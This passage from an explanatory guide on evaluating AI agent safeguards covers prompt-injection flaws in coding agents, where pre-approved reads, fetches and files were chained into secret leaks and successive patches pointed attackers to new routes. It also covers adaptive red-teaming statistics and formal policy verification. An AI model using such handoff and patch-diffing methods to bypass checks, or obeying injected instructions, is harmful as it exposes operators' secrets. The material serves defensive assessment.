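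Approved scripts often load further scripts, which don't have the token. The researchers therefore proposed a setting that lets an approved script pass on its approval. One of Google's Maps applications, with 4 million monthly users, had used a host list that needed five major changes in 2015. The list grew to 15 long entries and still included an unsafe one. After switching to tokens, the developers had not needed to change the policy again by the time the paper appeared.

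An assessor also needs to know whether an action must satisfy every rule or only one. Within one policy, a script may run if it satisfies either the host list or the token, so adding a host list to a token policy cancels the token's protection. If the site sends two separate policies, the browser requires a script to satisfy both.

Tokens leave some attacks open. If an attacker's text ends up inside an approved script, it runs with that script's approval. An attacker who can influence which address an approved script loads from may do better than under a host list, which would limit the choice of hosts.

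### Lists that go wrong without an edit

Approving hosts also creates ongoing work. *Complex Security Policy?* (Roth, Barron and colleagues, 2020) used the Internet Archive to follow the policies of 10,000 popular sites from 2012 to 2018. Airbnb began testing a list of 17 hosts in November 2014. Within five months, it was allowing scripts from any site with an encrypted connection, which removed most of the protection. It enforced a policy in May 2015, switched it off eight days later and restored it that same month. It then changed the policy 222 times up to December 2017, while still accepting scripts from any encrypted site. It did not settle on enforcing a limited list until March 2018.

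Many sites that tested a policy for restricting content gave up before enforcing one. Of 449 sites that ran such a test, 130 (29%) went on to enforce a policy. Testing first did keep the others from breaking their own pages.

Some lists became unsafe although nobody had edited them. Among 373 sites that listed domains for scripts, 50 (13%) had included at least one that an attacker might have been able to abuse. Some domains had expired, so a stranger could register them, and others contained typos or led to private network addresses. One expired domain, which would have passed a review on the day the developer added it, remained exploitable on a restaurant site's list for 39 days.

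In 2018, only 24 of the 478 sites that restricted scripts used one-time tokens. Both studies are now too old for their percentages to describe today's web, but the fault is still relevant because developers of AI agents have repeated it.

In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Code had pre-approved all of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models, for its web-reading tool. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the approval covered pages that an attacker controlled, and the agent's requests left traces there that could leak data. An operator's own restrictions on tools didn't stop these requests. A request to a public site can carry information out, even though the permission appeared to cover only reading. Anthropic has since released a fix and rated the flaw as medium severity, partly because an attacker first had to get the agent to read text they had supplied.

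### Approvals that pass from one stage to the next

Elad Meged of the security-testing firm Novee, who made that finding, examined coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He focused on automated workflows, in which an agent reads bug reports or proposed changes from strangers and acts on them without anyone checking each step. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that he tested the agents on the vendors' own repositories, using configurations the vendors supplied or recommended. He used prompt injection to get his instructions to the agent, but he attributed the flaws to the harness.

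Novee's (2026) announcement of his talks described the pattern as one component marking something as safe and another using it with greater authority. The cases below show how reasonable the decision to mark it safe could be.

| Agent | Approval | Why it seemed reasonable | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Run a command that only reads | The command changes nothing | The workflow published the output |
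| Claude Code | Fetch a page from a well-known site | The site is legitimate | The request carried data to a place outsiders could observe |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Trust the project folder's settings | A developer normally chooses the folder | An automated run loaded settings from a stranger's files |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Write a file in the workspace | This stage had few privileges | A more privileged stage read the file as instructions |

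In the first row, the workflow published its output by default. A reviewer who listed every permission and checked every pair could have missed the harmful pair, because publishing wasn't on the list.

Two of the vendors have confirmed the main facts in their advisories. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), a copy of Google's advisory, rates the Gemini CLI problem 10.0, the maximum severity, and credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. Google acknowledged that automated runs had automatically trusted project folders. It also found that one mode ignored the operator's detailed list of permitted commands, so permitting a single harmless command permitted any command. Google now requires explicit trust and applies the list in that mode, but warned that some existing workflows would stop working properly until their owners changed them.

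There is less public evidence for Codex. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that OpenAI responded by splitting the workflow into isolated jobs, which suggests that the company accepted the diagnosis.

Meged's employer sells security testing and gains from alarming results. His demonstrations also don't show how often real attackers have used these routes. But a different firm, AIR, later found a similar failure between review and use. Developers can pin a plugin by recording exactly which version reviewers approved. AIR found that four coding agents, the three Meged tested and GitHub Copilot, requested the approved version without confirming that they had received it. An attacker could therefore substitute different code. For three of the four agents, this depended on where the plugin's code was stored, and GitHub's own hosting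 prevented it. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed the flaw, Microsoft had not, and Google was retiring Gemini CLI.

### What the patches revealed

Meged found three flaws in Claude Code's workflow, the second and third after Anthropic had patched the previous one. The first let a command through a series of 23 checks because one check treated part of the command as harmless text, while the program that ran it did not. After Anthropic removed the agent's access to the shell, he obtained secrets using read commands that needed no approval. In the last round, he obtained them through the pre-approved site.

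He told Help Net Security that each patch showed "where the boundary had moved, which told us exactly where to look next". Developers install the harness on their own computers, so an outsider can compare the old version with the new one and see what the vendor has started to check. A new check on one route also suggests that the vendor still permits similar ones.

Each fix closed the hole Meged had reported, and he didn't consider the fixes careless. But the later attacks were harder to detect. The last one didn't connect to any server of his, wrote no files and left no logs. Anthropic paid him for every round, which he thought was fair. But he argued that paying for one bug at a time lets a vendor regard each as closed while the underlying weakness remains.

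Three rounds with an expert may be a poor guide to what ordinary attackers will do, and a patch that stops only less skilled attackers may still be worth having. Those are fair reasons to patch quickly, but they don't help an assessor who must judge the next release from a list of resolved findings. She should ask whether each fix removed the handoff or added a check to it. If it added a check, she can use the earlier findings to decide where to test next, as Meged did.

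### The confused deputy

Programmers met this kind of failure long before AI agents existed. In 1988, Norm Hardy described a program that translated users' code into a form that a shared computer could run. The program kept usage statistics in a system folder, so its operators had given it permission to write there. Users could also choose a file to receive debugging information. One user chose the billing file, which was in the same system folder. The user wasn't allowed to change that file, but the program was, and it overwrote the company's billing records.

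Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. It uses its legitimate powers on behalf of somebody who lacks them. The operating system correctly determined that the program was allowed to write to the file, but it did not check whose request the program was carrying out.

A coding agent that handles strangers' bug reports is in the same position as Hardy's program. The stranger can't read the repository's secrets, but the agent can, and a rule about what the agent may do will allow it to read them no matter who prompted it. Hardy's program received the user's file name separately from the name of its own statistics file, so a programmer could have attached different permissions to each. The agent's case is harder because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the stranger's text together, and nobody can reliably tell afterwards which of them led to a particular action.

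A cautious operator can limit a run that has read a stranger's text to the powers the stranger should have. This is safe but often impractical, because an agent that sorts bug reports must be able to label and answer them, which strangers may not be allowed to do. It helps to split the work into two stages, one that reads the report without access to secrets and another that holds the secrets but doesn't take instructions from the report. The protection then depends on what the first stage can pass to the second. The Codex case shows that a shared folder is enough to defeat this protection.

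### Where each approved output goes next

Meged's advice to teams is to follow whatever an agent produces or can influence until a later stage uses it with different privileges. An assessor can begin with every place where the harness calls something safe, read-only or pre-approved, and write down what that judgement assumed. For the company with the private notes, part of her record might look like this:

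| Approved action | Where the result goes | Privileges there | Question to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a private note | The text the model works from | All the agent's permissions | Can the same run post publicly? |
| Save a draft | The shared folder | The nightly job can publish | Does anything check the draft for private material? |
| Fetch a page from a trusted site | The text the model works from | All the agent's permissions | Who can write to that site, and who can see requests to it? |
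| Change a settings file | The start of the next session | Whatever the harness can do before its safeguards start | Who approved the new settings? |

The record should include defaults, logs, automatic updates and scheduled jobs, even if the policy mentions none of them. Someone also needs to be responsible for keeping it up to date, because a colleague who connects the shared folder to a customer newsletter creates a new route without changing any rule.

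The assessor can check part of the record by experiment. She puts a distinctive but harmless sentence in a private note, lets the agent do its ordinary work for a week, including tasks that use the note, and then searches for the sentence in every place an outsider can read. She should also look for summaries and translations, because an agent seldom copies a note word for word. If the sentence turns up on the public page, she has found a route that must be explained in the record. If it doesn't, she has learned only that the agent did not leak it during ordinary work.

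## Testing against an opponent who adapts

A week without a leak is a clean test run, and how much it shows depends on the number of tests in it. If an assessor tries 3,000 independent inputs on a rule and none gets past it, she can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. For any large number n of clean tests, the upper bound is close to 3/n, which is why it takes 300 clean campaigns to support a 1% limit.

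The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, and an attacker doesn't draw inputs that way. Suppose one input in a million gets past the rule. The 3,000 tests will miss all such inputs with probability 0.999999^3000, or 99.7%. The assessor's conclusion will still be true, since one in a million is far below 0.1%. But someone who tries a million random inputs has a 63% chance of finding at least one that works, and a program can try a million in seconds if the rule takes microseconds to run.

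Feedback makes the search much shorter. Suppose a false refund claim succeeds only if six details are right, and each detail has ten plausible versions, so one combination in a million works. A customer who learns only whether he got the money needs about half a million attempts on average, even if he never repeats one. If the agent's replies also show whether his latest change helped, he can find the right details one at a time and needs at most 55 attempts. The assessor's 3,000 random tests would almost certainly miss the working combination in both cases.

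### When attempts are not independent

The 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, at 1% each, assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often aren't. A deterministic rule that blocks a message once will block it every time, so only new inputs count as new attempts.

Targets also differ in how hard they are to attack. If target i has a chance p_i of failing on each attempt, the share of N targets that fail at least once in k attempts is

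(1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k].

If 100 targets each fail on 1% of attempts, about 63 will have failed at least once after 100 attempts on each. If instead ten of the targets fail on 10% of attempts and the other 90 never fail, the average failure rate per attempt is still 1%, but only the ten weak targets will have failed after 100 attempts on each. An operator can't tell from the average which kind of target it has. If its system is one of the ten, an attacker who keeps trying is almost certain to succeed.

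Developers of language models have begun to publish figures that show this effect. Their system cards, which describe a new model and its tests, sometimes give the success rate of prompt injection by number of attempts. The table compares some of these figures with the rates that would result if each attempt independently had the same chance of success as the first. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from the system card Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026.

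| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer's screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, benchmark from early 2026 | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, same benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
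| Claude Opus 5, same benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

Repeated attempts helped the attacker in every row, though less than the simple calculation predicts. The rows come from different tests, so they don't form a ranking.

Anthropic's card also shows that two nearly equal average failure rates can reflect different risks. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 scenarios in which the model operated a computer through its screen. With extended thinking on and no added safeguards, Opus 5 failed on 0.56% of the coding attempts and 0.54% of the computer-use attempts. The coding failures were spread over 13 scenarios, but the computer-use failures, about 15 in 2,800 attempts, all came from one scenario, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5% of the time. If each computer-use attempt had independently succeeded at the average rate, the attacker would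 have broken about nine of the 14 scenarios.

An assessor who receives only the attack success rate per attempt should ask for the results by scenario. A scenario in which the safeguard is weak may be unimportant to her company, or it may be the one task the company uses the agent for.

### How a fixed list of tests misleads

The calculation can err in the other direction when an attacker learns between attempts. A static test set leaves out this learning because testers choose the inputs beforehand, without using knowledge of the safeguard. In an adaptive evaluation, people or programs that know the safeguard change their attempts in response to what it does.

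| | Static test set | Adaptive evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' knowledge | Often only attacks that worked on other systems | The safeguard's design, and sometimes its internal scores |
| Feedback | None while the tests run | Each result influences the next attempt |
| Budget | The length of the list | A stated amount of time, money or attempts |
| When testing stops | At the end of the list | At the first failure, or when the budget runs out |

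In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models. Most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The paper, presented at USENIX Security in 2026, was written by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions. Its result is strong evidence about how people test safeguards, but it doesn't measure how often word lists or permission rules fail, because the defences were mostly special prompts, specially trained models and trained detectors.

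The attacks shared a simple procedure in which a person or program proposes an input, scores how close it came to succeeding, and uses the most promising inputs so far to produce the next ones. Nasr and colleagues used existing methods of this kind and chose for each defence the one they thought most likely to work.

They give two reasons why the original tests looked so good. Many developers had used known attacks to design or train their defences, so testing on similar attacks mostly measured how well the defence had learned them. Real attackers also have no reason to limit themselves to published attacks. Someone writing a readable rule can make the first mistake without training anything, like the developer who tested the word "refund" on promises that all contained it.

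Researchers had already learned this lesson in image recognition, where slight changes to a picture can make a program misclassify it. Variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. Nasr and colleagues argue that defences for language models are now tested less well than image defences were a decade ago, because developers reuse old prompts or run generic attacks on small budgets.

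Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can see a model's internals, those who can see its scores, and those who can see only its final output. Anyone who has the text of a readable rule has the first kind of access to that rule. They can test as many inputs as they like on their own computer and send only one that they know will pass, so the operator's logs will show a single accepted message. Limiting how many messages they can send therefore slows their search for a way past the model, but not for a way past the rule.

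Static tests are still worth keeping. They take little effort to run, anyone can repeat them, and they quickly show whether a change has brought back an old failure. A poor result is also informative, because a safeguard that fails against well-known attacks is unlikely to do better against new ones.

### What changes in fifteen rounds

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much an attacker gains from further attempts. In each of their 21 tasks, one language model does an ordinary job, such as sorting support tickets or reviewing code, and another tries to make it break a stated rule. The attacking model gets up to 15 rounds and has access to its earlier attempts and the replies to them. The defending model starts each round with no record of the earlier ones. Three models each played both roles, in 945 contests altogether.

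| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 failed | GPT-5.4 failed | Gemini 2.5 Pro failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Two of the models would have had perfect scores if testing had stopped after the first round. The researchers stopped after 15 rounds to limit computing costs, but the rates were still rising, so the last row doesn't show the maximum. Jain and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 rounds. The scoring may have changed between versions.

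More attempts would raise the success rate even if the attacker learned nothing, so the researchers ran a separate comparison on three of the tasks. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests. Attackers who also had 15 attempts but no memory of earlier ones succeeded in none of 36. The researchers put the upper limit for the success rate without memory at nearly 10%, but the difference between the two groups is too large to attribute to chance.

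Another experiment shows why attacks collected from other systems make a poor test. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attack sequences without changes. The sequences worked in 67% of trials against the model they had originally defeated, but in only 12% against the other two models. Someone who tested a new model on this collection would have thought it much safer than it was.

The choice of attacker had a large effect too. When Claude Opus 4.6 was the target, a copy of the same model won 15 of 105 contests as the attacker, while GPT-5.4 won three. A company that tested only with GPT-5.4 would have reported a failure rate of 3% instead of 14%. Using all three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as using the best one alone, but at three times the cost.

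These figures come from a fairly artificial setting in which the models produced text and had no real tools. The researchers had also revised the tasks so that attacks could emerge over several rounds, which probably makes the rise steeper than it would be for randomly chosen tasks. The result still counts against any test that allows only one attempt, but it doesn't predict how fast a particular company's agent will fail.

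How testers count failures can matter as much as the number of rounds. Jain and colleagues counted 108 successful attacks in their main analysis. When they searched each full reply for protected text, including quotations and refusals, the total rose to 152. In a task about confidential assessments of suppliers, the count rose from 0 to 24 of 45 contests. Some of these replies only repeated text that the attacker had supplied, so the higher count isn't necessarily more accurate. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand because attackers can also cause the models that grade tests to make errors. The refund agent is easier to grade because the payment records show whether money left the account.

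### Planning the test

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute recommends that a developer first state in writing what its safeguards must prevent, which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes. The developer should then describe the safeguards, collect evidence that they work, and plan when to assess them again, since new attacks can appear after release. Finally, it should decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The institute accepts static tests as part of the evidence, along with red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. It also wants third parties to gather the evidence or examine what the developer has gathered. The guidance concerns misuse of advanced models, but an assessor can follow the same steps for a refund rule.

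The assessor must next choose her testers. On a selection of the defences that Nasr and colleagues examined, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and human attackers succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the humans because it counts a case as a success if any of them succeeded, and more than 500 people took part in the competition for $20,000 in prizes. An assessor who hires two people for a week therefore shouldn't expect the same result.

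The advantage of automated testers is that they can start again whenever the system changes. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. OpenAI argues that existing approaches to red-teaming don't scale and that its latest models already do so well on common robustness tests that those tests reveal little. But an automated attacker can miss attacks. Jain and colleagues point out that a model trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse to write some of the attacks a person would try.

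People and programs are good at different parts of testing a readable rule. A person who reads the refund limit may wonder whether vouchers count. A program can then try thousands of combinations of amounts, dates and currencies to explore that idea. It seems sensible to begin with a few days of human testing and then have a program follow up on whatever the testers found suspicious.

The testers should know how the safeguard works because, as Kerckhoffs argued for ciphers, it should hold even when attackers know its design. One of the 12 defences relied on a hidden step. An automated attacker defeated it in 76% of cases without knowing about the defence and in 95% with full knowledge of the design, so secrecy helped, but not much. A company can measure how much its own secrecy helps by giving the rule to one group of testers and withholding it from another. If the informed group needs five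 hours to get past the rule and the other needs 40, secrecy delays the first successful attack by about 35 hours.

The assessor also has to decide what the system remembers during the test. In a further experiment by Jain and colleagues, attackers succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when the defending model started each round with no memory of earlier ones, but in only 17 when it could remember them and the attackers' instructions stayed the same. If real customers can start a new conversation, testing the refund agent in one long conversation could therefore make it look safer than it is.

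### Success rate or hours to the first failure

An attack's success rate depends on what the testers count as an attempt. If they send 999 messages that fail and then one that works, the rate is 0.1%. If they had instead thought for a day and sent only the message that works, they would have reported 100% for the same flaw in the safeguard.

The effort needed to find the first failure is often a more useful measure. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (2025) introduced the example safety case mentioned at the start, in which red-teamers estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer uses this estimate to judge how many would-be attackers the safeguards will deter.

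The time one tester takes to break a safeguard is an unreliable measure of its strength. Suppose testers have the same chance of success in every hour and need 20 hours on average. About one in 20 will succeed within the first hour, and about one in 20 will still be trying after 60 hours. Several testers should therefore work separately, and the report should give all their times.

If nobody succeeds, the hours spent still give a lower bound on the average time to break the safeguard. Suppose five experts spend 40 hours each, 200 in total, without breaking it. If the average were m hours, the chance of this happening would be e^(−200/m). That equals 5% when m is about 67, so with 95% confidence the average is at least 67 hours. The calculation assumes that the chance of success stays the same from hour to hour. Testers may become more likely to succeed as they learn, in which case the true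 average could be lower.

Testers should compare the cost of breaking a safeguard with everything an attacker can gain, including by reusing the method. Suppose an expert whose time costs $100 an hour needs 20 hours to get past the refund limit, and the method yields $300 per account. If we ignore the time spent opening accounts, he loses $1,700 if he uses the method on one account, recovers his costs by the seventh, and takes in $30,000 from 100 accounts after spending $2,000. A safeguard that is expensive to break once therefore protects the company only if something else stops the attacker from reusing the method.

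### The objection that no attacker has unlimited resources

Engineers may object that these tests assume an attacker who doesn't exist. Anthropic makes part of this point about its own figures, calling its threat model "deliberately permissive" because the attacker practises on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and each failed attempt raises the chance that someone notices them. Nasr and colleagues also assume that attackers have a great deal of computing power, and say they did not try to measure how hard each defence is to break.

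A safeguard's failure against a very strong attacker doesn't show that weaker ones will succeed. A shop shouldn't spend thousands of dollars to stop an attack that costs the attacker $5,000 and yields $40. This is a reason to state the attacker's budget in any claim about the safeguard and test up to that budget. A fixed list of old attacks doesn't represent a limited attacker, because even someone with little skill or money can change a message after it fails.

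Attackers have also succeeded with small budgets. Jain and colleagues allowed attackers only 15 messages, and the universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost about $58 to find. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that many real safeguards, including ciphers, rely on attackers' limited computing power. But breaking a good cipher would take more computing power than anyone has, whereas if a defence fails after 24 hours on a cluster of rented processors, anyone who can afford the rental can break it.

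The chance of detection should count in a safeguard's favour if the operator can demonstrate it. If the operator says it closes accounts after 20 suspicious requests, testers should attack with that control switched on to see whether it works and whether it also closes honest customers' accounts. They should also check whether an attacker can practise elsewhere first. Anyone can install a coding agent on their own computer and rehearse there without alerting the operator they intend to attack.

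Starting with the generous test is practical. If strong testers with full knowledge fail to break the safeguard, the assessor has good reason to expect weaker attackers to fail too. If the testers succeed, she can repeat the test with the knowledge and budget of the attacker in her claim, and learn whether the failure matters to this company.

### Reporting the result

In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 used a web browser with the company's strongest safeguards on, and no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, goes further than this result. When no failures occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, so 129 clean scenarios are compatible with failures in up to 2.3% of similar ones. Each scenario allowed ten attempts, but these don't amount to 1,290 independent tests,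 because attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Anthropic also selected the scenarios by hand, so the 2.3% bound holds only for scenarios much like them.

An attacker described as "adaptive" may not have adapted to the model being tested. In the coding tests described earlier, Anthropic tested Opus 5 with an automated attacker that had practised on the same scenarios but against older models. The benchmark that gave Opus 5 a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts used attacks from an earlier competition. Attackers who had practised on Opus 5 itself might have done better.

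Figures from different companies are even harder to compare. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, while Anthropic reported a 31.5% attack success rate for Opus 4.8. According to VentureBeat, these can't be compared directly because OpenAI's score measures resistance to known attacks in one setting, while Anthropic's rate comes from attackers who adapted. OpenAI's later figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% for direct attacks and 3.77% for instructions hidden in material an agent reads, are averages over its own test environments. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that they aren't the probability that an attacker will break into a working system.

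Independent testing under common conditions makes models easier to compare. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan measured how often 15 attacks were enough to compromise each model, and found rates from 2.3% to 94.3%. But a buyer can't apply a model's rate to her own agent, which has different tools, rules and data.

A statement of the test result should therefore repeat the terms of the original claim and specify which ones the test covered. For the refund rule, it might read as follows.

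From 7 to 25 September, six testers spent 600 hours running 60 campaigns against version 14 of the refund rule, on a copy of the live system with the same model, harness and tools. Two came from outside the company. All six knew the text of the rule and could reach the agent by chat, e-mail and attached documents. Each campaign ended when the tester had obtained more than $100 in a simulated month without a person's approval, or after 200 conversations. The payment records show that no campaign succeeded. If the campaigns were independent and customers attack as these testers did, the success rate is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. Each tester ran ten campaigns and probably reused ideas, so the true bound is higher. The test was too small to establish the 1% limit in the claim. No tester controlled the code of a payment tool or had the help of a dishonest approver. The result applies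 only to version 14 with the same model, harness and tools.

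## Proving that a rule holds, and what the proof assumes

However long testers work on the refund rule, they cover only attacks like the ones they try. A proof covers every request in a model, which is a mathematical description of the rule and the requests that can reach it. It shows that none of those requests leads to a specified bad result. No such proof exists if even one request in a million leads to that result.

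Rice's theorem shows that no method can decide, for every program, whether a rule about its behavior holds. But people can write access policies in languages simple enough for software to decide this in a fraction of a second.

### How a policy becomes a formula

AWS customers control access to their files and servers with policies made of allow and deny statements. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, the tool with which AWS translates these policies into logic. In the simplest case, a request has three parts: who is asking (p), what they want to do (a), and which file or other resource they want to do it to (r). Each statement becomes a condition on p, a and r. A policy with allow statements A1, A2 and so on, and deny statements D1, D2 and so on, permits a request when

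(A1 or A2 or …) and not (D1 or D2 or …).

The person checking the policy describes the forbidden requests in the same way, as a formula F. A program called an SMT solver then looks for values of p, a and r that make both formulas true. Any values it finds describe a forbidden request that the policy permits. If it shows that no such values exist, the policy blocks every request that fits F. The solver doesn't need to try requests one at a time, just as a person can see that no number is both below 3 and above 5 without trying any.

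### Two rules for an exam folder

Backes and colleagues use the example of a university course that keeps an exam and its answers in one folder. One of their policies has two rules:

1. Anyone may read any file in the course folder.
2. Students may not read the answers.

Suppose a reviewer wants only the teaching assistants to see the answers. She tries both files as a student and as an assistant, and all four results are correct. She then gives the solver these formulas:

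Policy: a = read, and r is in the folder, and not (p = student and r = answers)

Forbidden: a = read, and r = answers, and p ≠ assistant

The answers are in the folder, so the first rule allows anyone to read them, and the second makes an exception only for students. The solver therefore needs a person who is neither a student nor an assistant, and it could return

p = visitor, a = read, r = answers.

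The reviewer had thought of everyone on the course and nobody outside it, but the policy opens the folder to the public.

A safer policy lets students read the exam and lets assistants read both the exam and the answers. Only the rule for assistants covers the answers. That rule requires p = assistant, while the forbidden description requires p ≠ assistant, so no request can satisfy both. This result covers visitors, former students and accounts that don't exist yet.

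When Backes and colleagues wrote their paper, Zelkova couldn't yet show users a concrete request like the visitor's. The analysis for Cedar, a policy language that AWS later released as open source, can show one. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) demonstrate it in *Cedar* on a to-do list application. Its policies let all users create lists and see their own, but forbid interns to create any. A developer replaces these policies with a single rule that makes an exception for interns. The solver compares the old policies with the new one and returns an intern's request to see his own lists, which only the old policies allow. The developer can then limit the exception to creating lists. This comparison is useful after any edit because it can find changes that the old tests don't cover.

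Such questions took 75 milliseconds on average for Cedar's three sample applications, and Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen questions within 160 milliseconds. When Zelkova runs out of time or encounters something it can't translate, it returns "unknown", which an assessor should not count as proof. Cedar's designers left out general loops and some other features so that the questions given to the solver would always be decidable. Nearly all of this evidence comes from AWS's own engineers, though anyone can inspect and run Cedar.

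### Proofs about an agent's policy

Researchers have started to use these tools for AI agents. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a system in which a language model drafts a Cedar policy and a solver checks it against a fixed target. If the draft fails, the model receives any counterexample the solver found and tries again. The system met the target on all 221 tasks that came with a formal target, and it is also available as a plugin for Claude Code and Codex.

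Agents are harder to check than the exam folder because Cedar evaluates each request separately and has no memory of earlier ones. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* names this as a limit for agents whose work depends on the order of actions. A solver that examines single requests therefore won't find the leak from the private notes to the public page. The harness could record that a run has read private notes and attach this fact to every later request. A rule could then refuse public posts from such a run, and a solver could prove that it does, but the proof would assume that the harness's record is correct.

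The refund limit shows what can go wrong with such a record. Suppose the harness keeps a total, t, of what each customer has received this month, and the policy permits a further refund of x dollars only if

t + x ≤ 100.

It is easy to prove that no permitted request takes the recorded total above $100. But a customer could open two conversations and ask for $100 in each at the same time. If both checks read the total before either payment changes it, both get t = 0, and the company pays $200. The proof is still correct about each request, but its model doesn't include two requests that arrive together.

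### Is the proved property the one people wanted?

If the reviewer of the exam folder had used the solver to check whether any student could read the answers, it would have produced a valid proof that none could, even though the folder was open to the public.

AWS had to settle a similar question before it could offer customers a simple check for public data. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that Zelkova could check for public access only once somebody had defined it mathematically. AWS decided that a policy should grant access to a limited number of trusted parties, such as particular accounts, users or networks, and that anything wider counts as public. This definition still leaves open how to count parties. A company's network may have 65,536 addresses, and counting each one separately could make an ordinary policy look public. In *One-click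 Automated Reasoning in Amazon Web Services* (2020), a talk at the HCSS conference, AWS listed "getting users to specify correctness" among the problems it had faced in bringing the technology to market.

*AutoCedar* gives an idea of how often the stated target differs from the intended one. In a separate test on 200 cases with a reference policy, the system's policy would make the same decision as the reference on every request in 89% of cases, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the policy directly. *AutoCedar* also tested requests based on written requirements from healthcare, education and conference management. The system's list of roles, actions and resources could express only 85.4% of these requests, but its policy decided 99.3% of those correctly. Most of the failures therefore came from gaps in the list, which a solver can't detect.

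### Does the model match the running system?

*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than 30 such systems and stresses that a proof shows that a particular program meets a particular specification under particular hypotheses. One common hypothesis is that the software in use matches the model's behavior.

In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) explain that Cedar's developers wrote a model of about 1,700 lines and proved properties of it, such as that a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule. These proofs apply to the software that customers run only if it matches the model. The software has nearly 16,000 lines, and the team has no proof that it matches. Instead, the developers run millions of generated policies and requests through both every day and compare the answers.

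Work on the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, the program that checks policies for mistakes before use, including one that could make it run forever and that random testing had missed. The comparison and related tests found 21 others, including a disagreement about which ways of writing a network address were valid. Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed and the developers have since fixed. One was in the operation that decides whether a user belongs to a group, on which many policies depend. A proof about the model can't reveal a bug of this kind in the software.

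By design, the Cedar engine ignores any rule that causes an error, for instance by referring to a misspelt attribute. This is safe for a permit rule, but ignoring a forbid rule can let through a request that should have been blocked. The validator catches such mistakes in advance, provided that the real requests and data have the form the developer declared.

A proof about one policy may also fail to describe how several policies work together. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Ace, a role in one AWS account that requests a photo from a store in another account.

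| The store's policy admits Ace's account | Ace's own policy allows the request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Refused |
| No | Yes | Refused |
| Yes | Yes | Allowed |

The store's policy names the account but not Ace, so anyone who analyses that policy alone will conclude that Ace has no access. That conclusion is wrong in the last row, because the account has passed its permission on to Ace. Barnett and colleagues therefore modelled how the engine combines policies, and compared the model with the real engine on about 1,500 test cases. The two agreed every time, but the tests revealed two situations that AWS's public documentation didn't cover correctly. An outsider who modelled the engine from that documentation could have proved something false about it.

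Another approach is to generate the checking code itself and prove that it is correct, as *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) does for a more limited policy language. The paper concludes that both this method and Cedar's move trust elsewhere rather than eliminate it.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) investigated where faults remain in three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers, which follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code.

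| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A server applied an old update again when the network delivered it twice |
| Specification | 2 | The specification didn't require servers to carry out each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | After the proving program crashed, another tool reported that the code had passed |

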